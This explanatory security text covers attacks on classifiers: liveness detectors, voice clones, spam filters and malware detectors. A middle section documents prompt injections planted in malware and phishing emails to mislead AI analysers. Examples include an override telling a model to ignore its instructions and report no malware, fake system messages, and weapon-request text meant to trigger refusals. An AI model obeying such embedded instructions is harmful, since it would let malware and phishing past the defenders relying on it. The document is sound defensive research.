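| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Seven of the nine detectors rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users, the limit that Homeland Security uses, when staff took the pictures in office light. Four stayed below that limit when users took their own pictures, and only detector G did in low light. A statistical model fitted to all the results predicts that a typical detector that rejects 1.4% of genuine users under the best conditions would reject 2.8% when users take their own pictures and 5.4% in low light.

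The phone mattered nearly as much as the choice of vendor. In low light, detector C rejected 66% of users on the iPhone and 4% on the Samsung. A company that tried it only in a well-lit office, or on only one model of phone, could easily have thought it excellent.

Self-capture may not fully explain the higher errors in that column. The light was warmer in colour and came from a different direction, and the app cropped faces differently on the iPhone than on the other two phones. The study also did not test self-capture in low light, although someone opening an account in the evening might well be in low light.

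Howard and colleagues measured only how often genuine users were rejected. They included no attacks, so a program that accepted every picture would have had a perfect score, and the results cannot show whether detector G is also good at stopping fakes. Rejecting genuine users can still weaken security. Genuine users far outnumber attackers, and Howard and colleagues point out that a company facing many complaints may loosen a fragile detector until the complaints stop. The detector then lets more attacks through in good light as well as bad.

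### Cloned voices

Some banks identify customers by voice over the phone. The system turns a recording of the customer into a list of numbers and compares each new call with it, as a face matcher does with photographs. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) note that people generally consider voice patterns less reliable for recognition than faces or fingerprints.

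Voice cloning uses a recording of someone to make a computer speak in that person's voice. A good clone matches because it reproduces what the matcher measures, as a good gelatine finger does. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops an attacker who only plays back a recording, but not one whose program can speak any text in the victim's voice.

The difference between presentation and injection also applies to voice clones. If an attacker plays the clone through a loudspeaker next to a telephone, the loudspeaker and the room may leave traces in the sound. If the attacker feeds it straight into the call, those traces are missing, and the detector has to find faults in the synthetic speech itself. An ordinary telephone line also removes the highest frequencies, where some of the faults may lie. The bank has less evidence than in a video check, since it may receive only the sound and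 a telephone number. It can reduce the risk by treating a matching voice as just one piece of evidence and confirming large payments through a separate channel, such as the customer's banking app.

### What requirements and certificates cover

After the demonstration, Homeland Security recommended choosing document checks with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update reports that this recommendation is now part of NIST SP 800-63-4, the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity. At least two of the seven programs in the 2025 rally accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Even at a 10% error rate, an attacker who submits ten different forgeries has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the results are independent.

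The ISO/IEC standard for presentation attack detection covers only what an attacker shows to the sensor, so a liveness product can be certified under it without being tested against injected video.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has a broader programme for remote face verification. According to its *Battling Deepfakes with Certified Identity Verification*, accredited laboratories measure accuracy, liveness (including the detection of deepfakes) and differences in performance by skin tone, age and gender. A buyer should still ask how the deepfakes were presented to the product in the test, because a product that flags a deepfake shown on a tablet may have detected the tablet rather than the deepfake.

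## Emails and malware that give instructions to language models

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for a language model in an email or a program and sends it in the normal way. He hopes that a model will examine it and follow his instructions instead of the defender's. Unlike video injection, in which an attacker replaces the camera's signal during an identity check, prompt injection requires no such tampering.

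### One text for the task and the evidence

A company that filters email with a language model sends the model a prompt that describes the task, includes the email, and asks for a verdict of "phishing" or "safe". The prompt may also list warning signs such as urgent language. Malware analysts use models in a similar way. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes systems that extract the readable text from a suspicious file and ask a model to classify the file or explain what part of it does. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes some setups in which the model operates the analyst's tools itself and may have permission to run commands on a computer.

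Unlike a naive Bayes filter, which can only count the words in an email, a language model can follow instructions written in it. The model receives the defender's instructions and the attacker's email as one sequence of text. The defender can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat the text between them as evidence. But the markers are also text, so an attacker who guesses them can include copies in the email to make his instructions appear to be outside it.

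### The sample from June 2025

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet. Check Point's researchers found text in it that told any language model reading the code to ignore its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

Skynet's instructions failed on both models the researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which carried on analysing the code. The researchers thought the passage was badly written and probably far from working. The test was small, with two models in one setup, but it gives no reason to think that Skynet would have fooled a commercial product.

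The program also seemed unfinished. It checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, read files that included a private login key, and started software for hiding network traffic. But it only printed the stolen data on the screen, and it prepared resources it never used. Check Point thought it was an isolated component or an experiment, and could not tell whether the author seriously expected the injection to work.

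Skynet was probably not the first program of this kind. Fetterman, who works for the security company Cisco Talos, considers FRUITSHELL the first. It is a short script, dated to January 2025 by its file name, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, written for language models, describes the script as a prime number generator that needs no analysis. Over the following 15 months, Talos found an identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four sources. The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because adding it takes little effort and doesn't affect how a script runs.

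Attackers also borrow from security instructors. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one text used to evade detection to an instructor who trains people to simulate attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed criminal use.

### Attacks found in 2026

Some attackers try to convince the model that their material is harmless. In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found a script for disguising internet traffic. The script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages, according to Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026). The email security company Sublime Security found phishing emails with long harmless passages in type too small for people to see. One contained an Adidas newsletter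 and another a whole romance novel. Sublime's Luke Wescott told IT Brew, in *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, that he had seen a few dozen such emails in one week, but said, "We did not see it work".

Some malware tries to stop the analysis before the model reaches a verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data. The company attributes the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages, such as warnings that memory has run out or the session has expired. These imitate the markers that an analysis system might put around a file, so the model may mistake them for messages from that system. SentinelLABS did not report testing whether they worked.

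Model developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers have tried to use these refusals against defenders. According to *Хакеры внедряют в малварь промпты о ядерном оружии* (2026), in the Russian magazine Xakep, attackers put fake instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons into Python packages in June 2026. The packages were linked to three malware campaigns, Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades. SC Media reported that the Hades campaign included 37 malicious files in 19 packages and stole passwords and access keys from software developers.

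The antivirus company ESET found a similar trick in a script used against an organisation in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. A comment in the script contains a request for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) warns that a model that rightly refuses the request may also stop examining the malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) attributes the script to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia.

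The latest email case targeted the recipient's AI assistant rather than a filter. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with hidden text that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. In July 2025, IT Brew reported that researchers had used hidden text to make an email summary include a false security alert.

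### How often injected instructions work

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 with a framework called LLM-PEA. The framework covers three types of attack: prompt injection, rephrasing an email in professional language, and translating it.

The researchers used six kinds of injection, in which they gave the model a new task, posed as its administrator, described the email as part of a genuine business deal, expressed complete certainty that the email was safe, dismissed earlier warning signs as mistakes, or claimed that security systems had verified the sender. They added the new-task injection to 1,000 phishing emails, and all six kinds to 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had already rephrased.

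| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack, 2,000 emails (half phishing) | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| Phishing missed with one kind of injection, 1,000 emails | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Rephrased phishing missed without injection, 189 emails | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Rephrased phishing missed with injection, 1,134 tests | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Many of the misses in Grok-3's 12.3%, which looks like the worst result, may have been ordinary errors, because the model also misclassified 12% of emails without an attack. Hasan and colleagues do not say how many of the same 1,000 emails it missed without the injection.

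The last two rows suggest that injection can backfire. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rephrased emails, but only 2.9% when they also contained an injected instruction. GPT-4o's miss rate fell too, while Grok-3's rose slightly. Instructions on how to classify an email look suspicious, which may be why two of the models caught more of these emails. The paper's conclusion gives success rates of 10% to 40% for its attacks, well above most of its figures for injection.

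In a larger experiment, Cloudflare researchers took 100 known malicious or abusive scripts, added comments throughout claiming that the code was safe, and asked seven models to assess them. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and about 99% when they made up more than half. The researchers concluded that a few comments deceive models, while a large number reveal the attack.

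Script size probably explains much of this difference. The same few comments make up a smaller share of a large script than of a small one, and the models often missed large malicious scripts even without comments. The effect is much weaker among scripts of similar size.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
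| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The average detection rate across the seven models was 68% without comments, 67% with twenty and 75% with a thousand. But the effect varied widely between models. Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67% and raised another's from 65% to 75%. Defenders therefore have to test the model they use.

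Fetterman reports a higher success rate for attackers than LLM-PEA does. Talos studied 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, and found that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. LLM-PEA's rate is an average over six fixed texts rather than a result for the best techniques.

Neither LLM-PEA nor Cloudflare's experiment included an adaptive attacker, who would rewrite the text after seeing each verdict. Such an attacker might succeed more often than the attacks they tested, which had low success rates. Weak attacks had similarly made an Android malware detector look secure.

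### Why an instruction is not just another good word

Good words and injected instructions both exploit content that the sender controls. But a good word only shifts the score, and the filter still adds up the evidence as designed.

An injected instruction is meant to replace the model's assigned task. If the model follows an instruction to answer "safe", the rest of the email doesn't affect the verdict. Injection can also cause things that adding good words cannot, such as a refusal, a false summary or, if the model has the necessary permissions, a command run on the analyst's computer. It is less predictable than adding good words, because an injected sentence may decide the verdict, have no effect or make the model more likely to flag the email.

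Sublime's romance novel is closer to a good word attack, because it contains no instructions and only surrounds the phishing message with harmless text. A similar effect may have helped large scripts in Cloudflare's test, since many contained a lot of ordinary library code. Cloudflare concluded that this code diluted the models' attention. However, the longest input any model accepted was 2.8 MB, so none could have read a script of over 3 MB in full. The researchers shortened 47 scripts to fit, and may have cut some of the malicious lines.

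Spammers have also adopted a method used to hide injected instructions, but their emails contain no instructions to a language model. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe spam with invisible characters inserted into words that suggest spam. A filter may read "funding" as "fun" and "ding", while a person sees the whole word. Microsoft's daily detections of this method rose from about 21,000 to over 1.3 million on one day in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026). The method is a new form of disguised spelling and works on filters that do not use a language model.

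### Keeping instructions out of the evidence

Fetterman, SentinelLABS and Barracuda all advise defenders to treat the material being examined as evidence and never as instructions. Markers around the material help signal this to the model, but they cannot enforce it, and the fake messages in Gaslight were designed to imitate such markers.

A defender can also remove text that has no function before passing the input to the model. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code and replacing variable names with neutral ones, since an attacker could call a harmful function "friendly". Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters from emails. Deleting comments would have removed the texts in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker, but not the one in Skynet, which was part of the program's data. These steps also wouldn't remove an instruction in the visible text of an email.

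The system should record such text before deleting it, because an instruction to an AI analyst is itself suspicious. Fetterman argues that such instructions are always detectable, since they must be in plain text for a model to read them. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. Cloudflare also warns that detection could cause false alarms, because legitimate AI programs contain instructions to models too.

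Another approach is to extract facts in one step and judge them in another. For an email, the first step would record the sender's domain, the destination of each link and the type of attachment. For a program, it would record the addresses the program contacts and the files it opens. Ordinary software can do much of this without a language model. The second step would receive only these facts, so an instruction in the email or program to answer "safe" would never reach it. The protection is weaker if a language model extracts the facts, since an injected instruction could make the model omit a fact or copy the instruction into a free-text field.

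Cloudflare suggests a related check, which compares a script's stated purpose with what it does. FRUITSHELL would fail this check because it contains no code for generating prime numbers. Neither Cloudflare's experiment nor LLM-PEA measured how well any of these defences works, including against an attacker who knows about them.

### Limiting what the model can decide

No method of separating instructions from evidence is known to be reliable, so it is safer to limit the damage when a model obeys the wrong instructions. Most importantly, the model should not be able to release a message or clear a file by itself.

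Suppose conventional checks stop 950 of 1,000 phishing emails and wrongly stop 500 legitimate ones. If a language model can release stopped emails and an injected instruction works 4% of the time, 38 more phishing emails reach their readers. If the model can only stop additional emails, the 950 stay stopped whatever instructions they contain. This resembles a monotonic malware detector and has a similar drawback, because the model can no longer release the 500 legitimate emails and a person has to review them.

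The same rule should apply when the model gives no usable answer. In Cloudflare's test, two of the most capable models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained a thousand or more comments. If the system lets a file through whenever it receives no verdict, an attacker only has to cause a refusal, as GuardBreaker's creator intended. Holding the file is safer, although an attacker could then send many such files to overload the reviewers.

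A model that analyses malware rarely needs permission to run commands outside an isolated machine. For assistants that handle email, Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. That person should read the original email and confirm the change with the supplier, because the assistant's summary may repeat the attacker's claims.

Conventional checks remain useful because they don't follow instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that pattern matching and rules about a program's behaviour still work on malware that contains such text. ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security that some of these checks may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells products that combine several kinds of checks, but the argument does not depend on that.

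These checks can fail too. A month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, none of the static scanners there detected it, although Apple had already added a rule that recognised that exact file. The phishing email that Barracuda reported came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation checks, and its password-protected attachment was hard for filters to inspect.

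## Testing a classifier against an adversary

The researchers who measured injected instructions used texts they had written in advance. An ordinary accuracy test is even milder, because nobody wrote its inputs to defeat that classifier. To find out how a classifier will withstand attacks, a designer has to simulate them before release. Biggio and colleagues contrast this with the usual "reactive" arms race, in which the designer repairs a filter after spammers have beaten it. If the designer simulates attacks first, real spammers have to work harder to find a weakness, and the filter should need fewer repairs.

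### From a threat model to a curve

In Biggio and colleagues' procedure, the designer first specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in a threat model. For a spam filter, the designer might assume that the spammer wants to deliver as much spam as possible and knows the weight the filter gives each word. The designer might also assume that the spammer can add or disguise up to n words in each email but cannot influence the training data.

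The designer then works out that spammer's best attack. This is easy if the filter adds up word weights. The designer goes through the words by weight, largest first, ignoring sign. He adds absent words that lower the score and disguises present words that raise it, until he has made n changes.

The next step is to build data that contain the attack. Each class becomes a mixture of examples that the attacker has altered and examples that he has left alone:

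P(x | class) = P(altered | class) × P(x | class, altered) + P(unaltered | class) × P(x | class, unaltered)

The unaltered examples come from the collected data, as in an ordinary test, and the altered ones come from the simulated attack. A program randomly chooses a class and whether the attacker has altered the example, then picks an example from the matching pool, repeating this until the set is large enough. If half of 10,000 test emails are spam and the spammer alters a fifth of the spam, the set will contain about 5,000 legitimate emails, 4,000 ordinary spam emails and 1,000 disguised ones. The designer alters only the test set to simulate evasion and only the training set to simulate poisoning.

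Finally, the designer measures the classifier's performance, repeats the test with stronger attacks, and plots the results as a security evaluation curve. The curve shows performance against attack strength, such as the number of changed words or the share of poisoned training data. The point at zero strength is the ordinary test result. The rest of the curve matters because nobody knows in advance how much effort attackers will make, and two classifiers that perform equally well without an attack can decline at very different rates as attacks get stronger.

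### Eight spam filters that looked the same

Biggio and colleagues tried the procedure on three kinds of system. For spam, they took the first 20,000 emails of a public collection from 2007, trained on the earlier half and tested on the later half. They compared eight classifiers, using two learning methods with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The methods were a support vector machine and logistic regression, both of which, as used here, add up word weights. They scored each filter by how much spam it caught across false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, since a filter that blocks more than 10% of legitimate mail is of little use.

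Without an attack, the eight classifiers performed very similarly, so a designer could have chosen any of them. Under attack, they declined at different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, and choosing it would not have reduced ordinary accuracy. But all the spam got through every classifier, including this one, after somewhere between 30 and 50 word changes, depending on the classifier.

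The spammer in this test knew every weight, so a real spammer would probably need to make more changes. Biggio and colleagues also altered the feature values directly rather than rewriting the emails. This shortcut is much safer for words than for PDF files, because adding or disguising a word usually changes only the matching feature.

### A face and a fingerprint

Many people expect a system that checks two biometric traits to be harder to fool than one that checks a single trait, because an impostor should have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this with stored match scores for 517 people from a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher. The system combined the two scores by asking how much more often such a pair occurs among rightful users than among impostors:

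ratio = P(face score, fingerprint score | rightful user) / P(face score, fingerprint score | impostor)

The system accepted a person if the ratio exceeded a threshold. With the threshold set to accept one ordinary impostor in 1,000 (a false acceptance rate of 0.001), the genuine acceptance rate was 0.90. The false acceptance rate rose to 0.10 when the impostor had a perfect copy of the victim's face, and to about 0.70 with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The genuine acceptance rate stayed at 0.90, so an operator watching only rightful users would not have noticed the attacks.

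One fake can be enough because the system multiplies the ratios for the face and the fingerprint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 and the impostor's own face gives a ratio of 1/20, which counts against him. If the copied fingerprint gives a ratio of 10,000, the product is 500 and the system lets him in. Multiplying the ratios assumes, as Biggio and colleagues' system did, that the two scores are independent within each class. The system was trained on impostors who presented their own fingers, so it treated a close fingerprint match as nearly conclusive.

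Biggio and colleagues simulated fakes, rather than making them, by replacing the impostor's score for the copied trait with a score from the victim's real one. They acknowledged that this may be too pessimistic. A moulded finger usually loses some detail and may score lower than the live finger, and many systems include a detector for fakes. The 0.70 is therefore better read as a high estimate for an attacker who copies one trait than as a forecast.

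However, the main conclusion would hold even after a large correction. If only one fake fingerprint in ten scored as well as the real finger and the other nine always failed, the false acceptance rate would still be 0.07, seventy times the figure from the ordinary test. A designer who needs a better estimate has to make and test actual fakes and report the result for the most successful type, as the ISO/IEC standard requires.

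### A setting that reversed under poisoning

The last experiment tested a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Since it keeps learning from live traffic, an attacker can first send harmless packets that resemble the planned intrusion, so that the intrusion will later look normal.

The designer had to choose a setting that controls how closely the model follows individual training examples. Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next, plus 205 packets from real intrusions. A close fit (a setting of 0.5) did slightly better than a loose fit (0.01) when nobody poisoned the data. Once poisoned packets made up about 1% of the training data, the close fit did worse. The loose fit hardly changed until the poisoned share exceeded 30%.

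The close fit formed a narrow peak of "normal" around every training packet, including the attacker's. The loose fit drew a smoother boundary, which a few odd packets could not shift. The simulated attacker was strong, because its packets had exactly the same feature values as the intrusions in the test. Even so, a designer who expects any poisoning would probably accept the loose fit's small loss of accuracy.

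### Testing in time order

Biggio and colleagues kept their emails and packets in chronological order, but many researchers split malware collections at random. A detector can then be trained on programs newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a test program from 2015 may have a close relative from 2016 in the training data, which a real detector in 2015 could not have been trained on.

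Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes for 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by a system function that did not exist when the malware was written.
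- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the team chose 10%.

They reported results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of malware detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends heavily on the share of malware in the test set. A useless program that flags every app scores 0.95 if 90% of the test apps are malicious, but only 0.18 if 10% are. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, reports the same effect in a real detector. DeepDrebin, a neural network trained on data that were 90% malware, scored 0.84 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.39 when 10% were.

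The table shows the effect of time order when both the training and test data contained 10% malware. In the time-ordered tests, each detector learned from apps from 2014 and then classified later apps without retraining.

| Detector | Apps from | F1, random split | F1, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014 to 2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014 to 2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014 to 2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
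| DeepDrebin | 2014 to 2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

A single average can hide when the decline happens, so Pendlebury and colleagues calculate performance for each month and then take the area under the resulting curve. With N months and a score f(k) in month k, the Area Under Time (AUT) is:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. A detector that scores 1 every month has an AUT of 1.

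The choice of test also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, partly because 86% of the apps in that test were malicious. In a two-year test that kept the apps in time order, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although Drebin beat the network in the first few months. The network fell behind Drebin in Kan and colleagues' four-year test, but the two studies are not strictly comparable because the four-year test used a different sample of apps and only the 10,000 most important features.

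These corrections may be too large for a detector that its owner retrains every month. But both teams left out apps that only one to three antivirus products flagged, which are probably among the hardest to classify, so the corrections may also be too small. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the size of the Android correction does not apply to them.

### Testing on malware that others missed

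Ordering files by time makes a test more realistic, but most of the malware in such a test was not hard to detect. EMBER2024 helps address this with an evasive test set of 6,315 files that antivirus products initially failed to detect. Joyce and colleagues found these files by collecting antivirus results within a day of each file's first upload to VirusTotal and checking again at least 90 days later. About half are 32-bit Windows programs.

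Criminals made these files, so a tester does not have to guess what real evasive malware looks like. But the files had got past other companies' products, and the criminals never had the chance to adapt them to the classifier being tested. The set also breaks the rule on time order, because it covers all 64 weeks of the collection, including the first 52, which supplied the training data. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies from the training data only if they came from the same week, so a classifier may have learned from a close relative of an evasive file. Its results on this set, though poor, therefore overstate, if anything, how well it would detect new evasive malware.

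### Common errors

Arp and colleagues list ten errors that make security classifiers look better than they are. The table gives an example of each.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | taking malicious apps from one store and harmless apps from another |
| Inaccurate labels | trusting antivirus verdicts that vendors copied from one another |
| Data snooping | training on malware from after the test date |
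| Spurious correlation | recognising old office mail instead of recognising phishing |
| Settings chosen on the test data | calculating the threshold for a fake-finger detector from the test fakes |
| Weak comparison | comparing a complex network only with similar networks |
| Unsuitable measure | reporting 98% accuracy when a sixth of the malware gets through |
| Base-rate fallacy | ignoring that harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones |
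| Laboratory-only test | testing a liveness detector only in good office light |
| Inadequate threat model | assuming that an attacker can add content but not remove it |

All 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed contained at least three of these errors. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems that the reviewers found. The team wrote to the 135 researchers responsible, and the 49 who replied all agreed that their paper might contain at least one of the errors.

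Weak comparisons can hide that a complex method was unnecessary. Arp and colleagues re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code, and found that a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that researchers read Arp and colleagues' list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

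### Why the attacker in the test must adapt

Testing a defence only on stored examples of the attack that prompted it can overstate how well it works, because attackers can adapt. The earlier spam email scored +4 against a threshold of 0 and got through with eleven good words worth -0.4 each. If the designer makes the filter ignore those eleven words, every stored copy of the padded email scores +4 again and is blocked. But a spammer who knows about the change can get through again by using eleven other words of the same value.

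Arp and colleagues advise testers to assume an adaptive attacker and, where possible, one who knows everything about the system. A defence can do much worse in such a test, as PDFrate did against Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attack.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up with concept drift. AdvDA converts each Windows program into an image and retrains every month on a fixed set of older files plus 500 newly labelled ones. Li and colleagues tested each version on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in those months had not appeared the month before.

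Li and colleagues' first attacker knew the whole model and adjusted the image's pixels step by step to make the program look harmless. The attack succeeded every time against the undefended detector, so keeping up with drift gave no protection against deliberate evasion. They then trained the detector on examples disguised by the same method, with each pixel changed by at most 2/255 of its range. Against new attacks with the same limit, the best versions of this defence let through only 2% to 5% of the malware.

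With the threshold set to allow 2% false positives, the version that had resisted best let through an average of 70% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Training on these larger changes reduced this average to 9%.

The second attacker was allowed to do more, but a malware author has no reason to stop at 2/255. The limits come from work on image recognition, where keeping changes small matters because people look at the pictures, and nobody looks at malware as a picture. A malware author does need a working program, however, and this attack changed only the detector's input, without building any programs. The 70% therefore measures how narrow the defence was, and real malware might get through less often.

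Li and colleagues' second attack, MalGuise, did build altered programs, using only the detector's scores. It got 13% of the malware past the undefended AdvDA. A figure this low could be due to a strong detector or faulty attack software, so they also ran MalGuise on an older detector, where it succeeded over 90% of the time. Training AdvDA on MalGuise's output cut the attack's success rate to 5%. When Li and colleagues trained on altered versions of the older malware as well, the rate fell to 3%, but the detector then recognised far less unaltered malware and took 77 times as long to train as the undefended AdvDA.

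The pixel attack still succeeded every time against both versions of the detector trained on MalGuise's programs, and training on altered pixels gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. The exact percentages are uncertain because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions had caught, which in one month left just 54 files at the strictest threshold.

A tester can check whether an adaptive attack is strong enough by removing the limits on what it may change. A spammer who may change every word can turn his message into a legitimate email, so his success rate should reach 100%. If it does not, the attack is probably flawed. It also helps to have people who did not build the defence attack it. Hidost's designers tested the strongest attack they could think of, and others later found a better one.

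### Attacks that nobody has modelled

An attack can prove that a classifier has a weakness, but its failure shows only that this attack did not work within its budget. Biggio and colleagues describe their results as dependent on the data, and the results also depend on which attacks they chose. Even if a designer in 2005 had tested a filter against every possible change of words, he would not have learned how it would handle the image spam that arrived in 2006, which carried its message in images instead of text.

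Mathematical proofs have this limit too. A monotonic malware detector is guaranteed to resist evasion by any amount of added content, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes something. A designer can widen the threat model each time someone thinks of a new attack, but no test can establish that it includes every possible attack.

### A test plan for one spam filter

Suppose a company with 2,000 email accounts receives 10,000 emails a day, half of them spam. Its filter scores each email by adding up the weights of its words, and is retrained every week, partly on users' reports. The limits in the plan below are invented, and another organisation would set its own based on its losses from each kind of error.

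The team collects a year of mail and keeps it in chronological order. It trains the filter on weeks 1 to 35, using only the labels available at the end of week 35. It chooses the threshold and other settings on weeks 36 to 39, then tests on weeks 40 to 52, which nobody looks at before the settings are final. People check a random sample of the test labels and every apparent false positive. Emails with doubtful labels stay in the test, and the team reports them separately. It also reports results for each week, once with the filter frozen and once with the usual retraining.

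The 13 test weeks contain about 455,000 legitimate emails. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the filter would wrongly block about 228 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.007 percentage points if the errors are independent. At that rate, the company would have two or three legitimate emails blocked a day.

| Attacker | Budget | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.05% of legitimate mail blocked, 2% of spam missed |
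| Spammer without feedback | 200 added words per email | 5% of spam missed |
| Spammer with a test account | 5,000 test messages, 30 changed words per email | 15% of spam missed |
| Spammer who knows every weight | 10 changed words per email | 25% of spam missed |
| Spammer with a language model | 10 rewrites of each email | 15% of spam missed |
| Sender of poisoned emails | 1% of training messages, at any length the system accepts | 0.1% of legitimate mail blocked |
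| Owner of hijacked accounts | false reports from 20 accounts | 4% of spam missed |

The budgets for added words, test messages and poisoned emails are based on the experiments by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues. The other budgets are guesses. For the rewriting attack, someone has to read a sample of the rewritten emails to confirm that they still ask for the money or the password.

The team runs every attack against the complete filter, including any defences, and creates new attacks for each candidate. For the spammer who knows every weight, it also plots the whole curve. Two candidates might give these results:

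| Changed words per email | Spam missed by filter A | Spam missed by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 38% | 19% |
| 20 | 81% | 47% |
| 30 | 99% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

A would do better than B in an ordinary test. Under the plan, A fails when an attacker changes ten words and B passes, but B misses about 15 more spam emails a day across the company when nobody is attacking.

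The team uses a shorter test for the weekly retraining. Before each new version goes into use, the team measures its false positives on recent mail, replays stored attacks, and runs a small new search for good words. If the new version fails, the old one stays in place while someone examines the week's training data.

The team repeats the full test whenever it changes the features, the learning method or the threshold. It also repeats the test if reports of missed spam double within a week, or if the filter blocks more than five legitimate emails a day for three days running. Otherwise, it repeats the test every three months. It uses new mail because emails are no longer a fair test once people have adjusted the filter in response to its results on them. When spam takes a form the table doesn't cover, such as words broken up by invisible characters, the team adds a row with a budget and a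 limit, and tests the current filter against it without waiting for the next retraining.

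## What the cases share, where they differ and how to design for them

Weekly retraining suits a spam filter because the company can easily replace the filter and one missed advertisement does little harm. By contrast, a passport office that accepts a morphed photograph may not get the passport back for ten years. The table compares the eight cases on the points that matter most when choosing a defence, though most of its entries are rough judgements.

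| Case | What the attacker controls | What must survive | Feedback | Cost of a try | Cost of a false alarm | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to spam | text and pictures of the email | an offer the reader understands | test accounts show what arrives | far less than a cent | a lost email | hours to a week |
| Poisoned training data | emails, files or reports the system learns from | nothing, if the system accepts the data for training | little, and late | low, but hijacked accounts cost more | often the attacker's goal | one retraining, after someone finds the bad data |
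| Malicious PDFs | almost the whole file | a working exploit | a score or verdict from a public service | seconds of computing | a blocked document | the next retraining |
| Cylance bypass | almost the whole program file | working code | unlimited exact scores on the attacker's own copy | almost nothing | a blocked program, perhaps for every customer | quick on the vendor's servers, slower on customers' computers |
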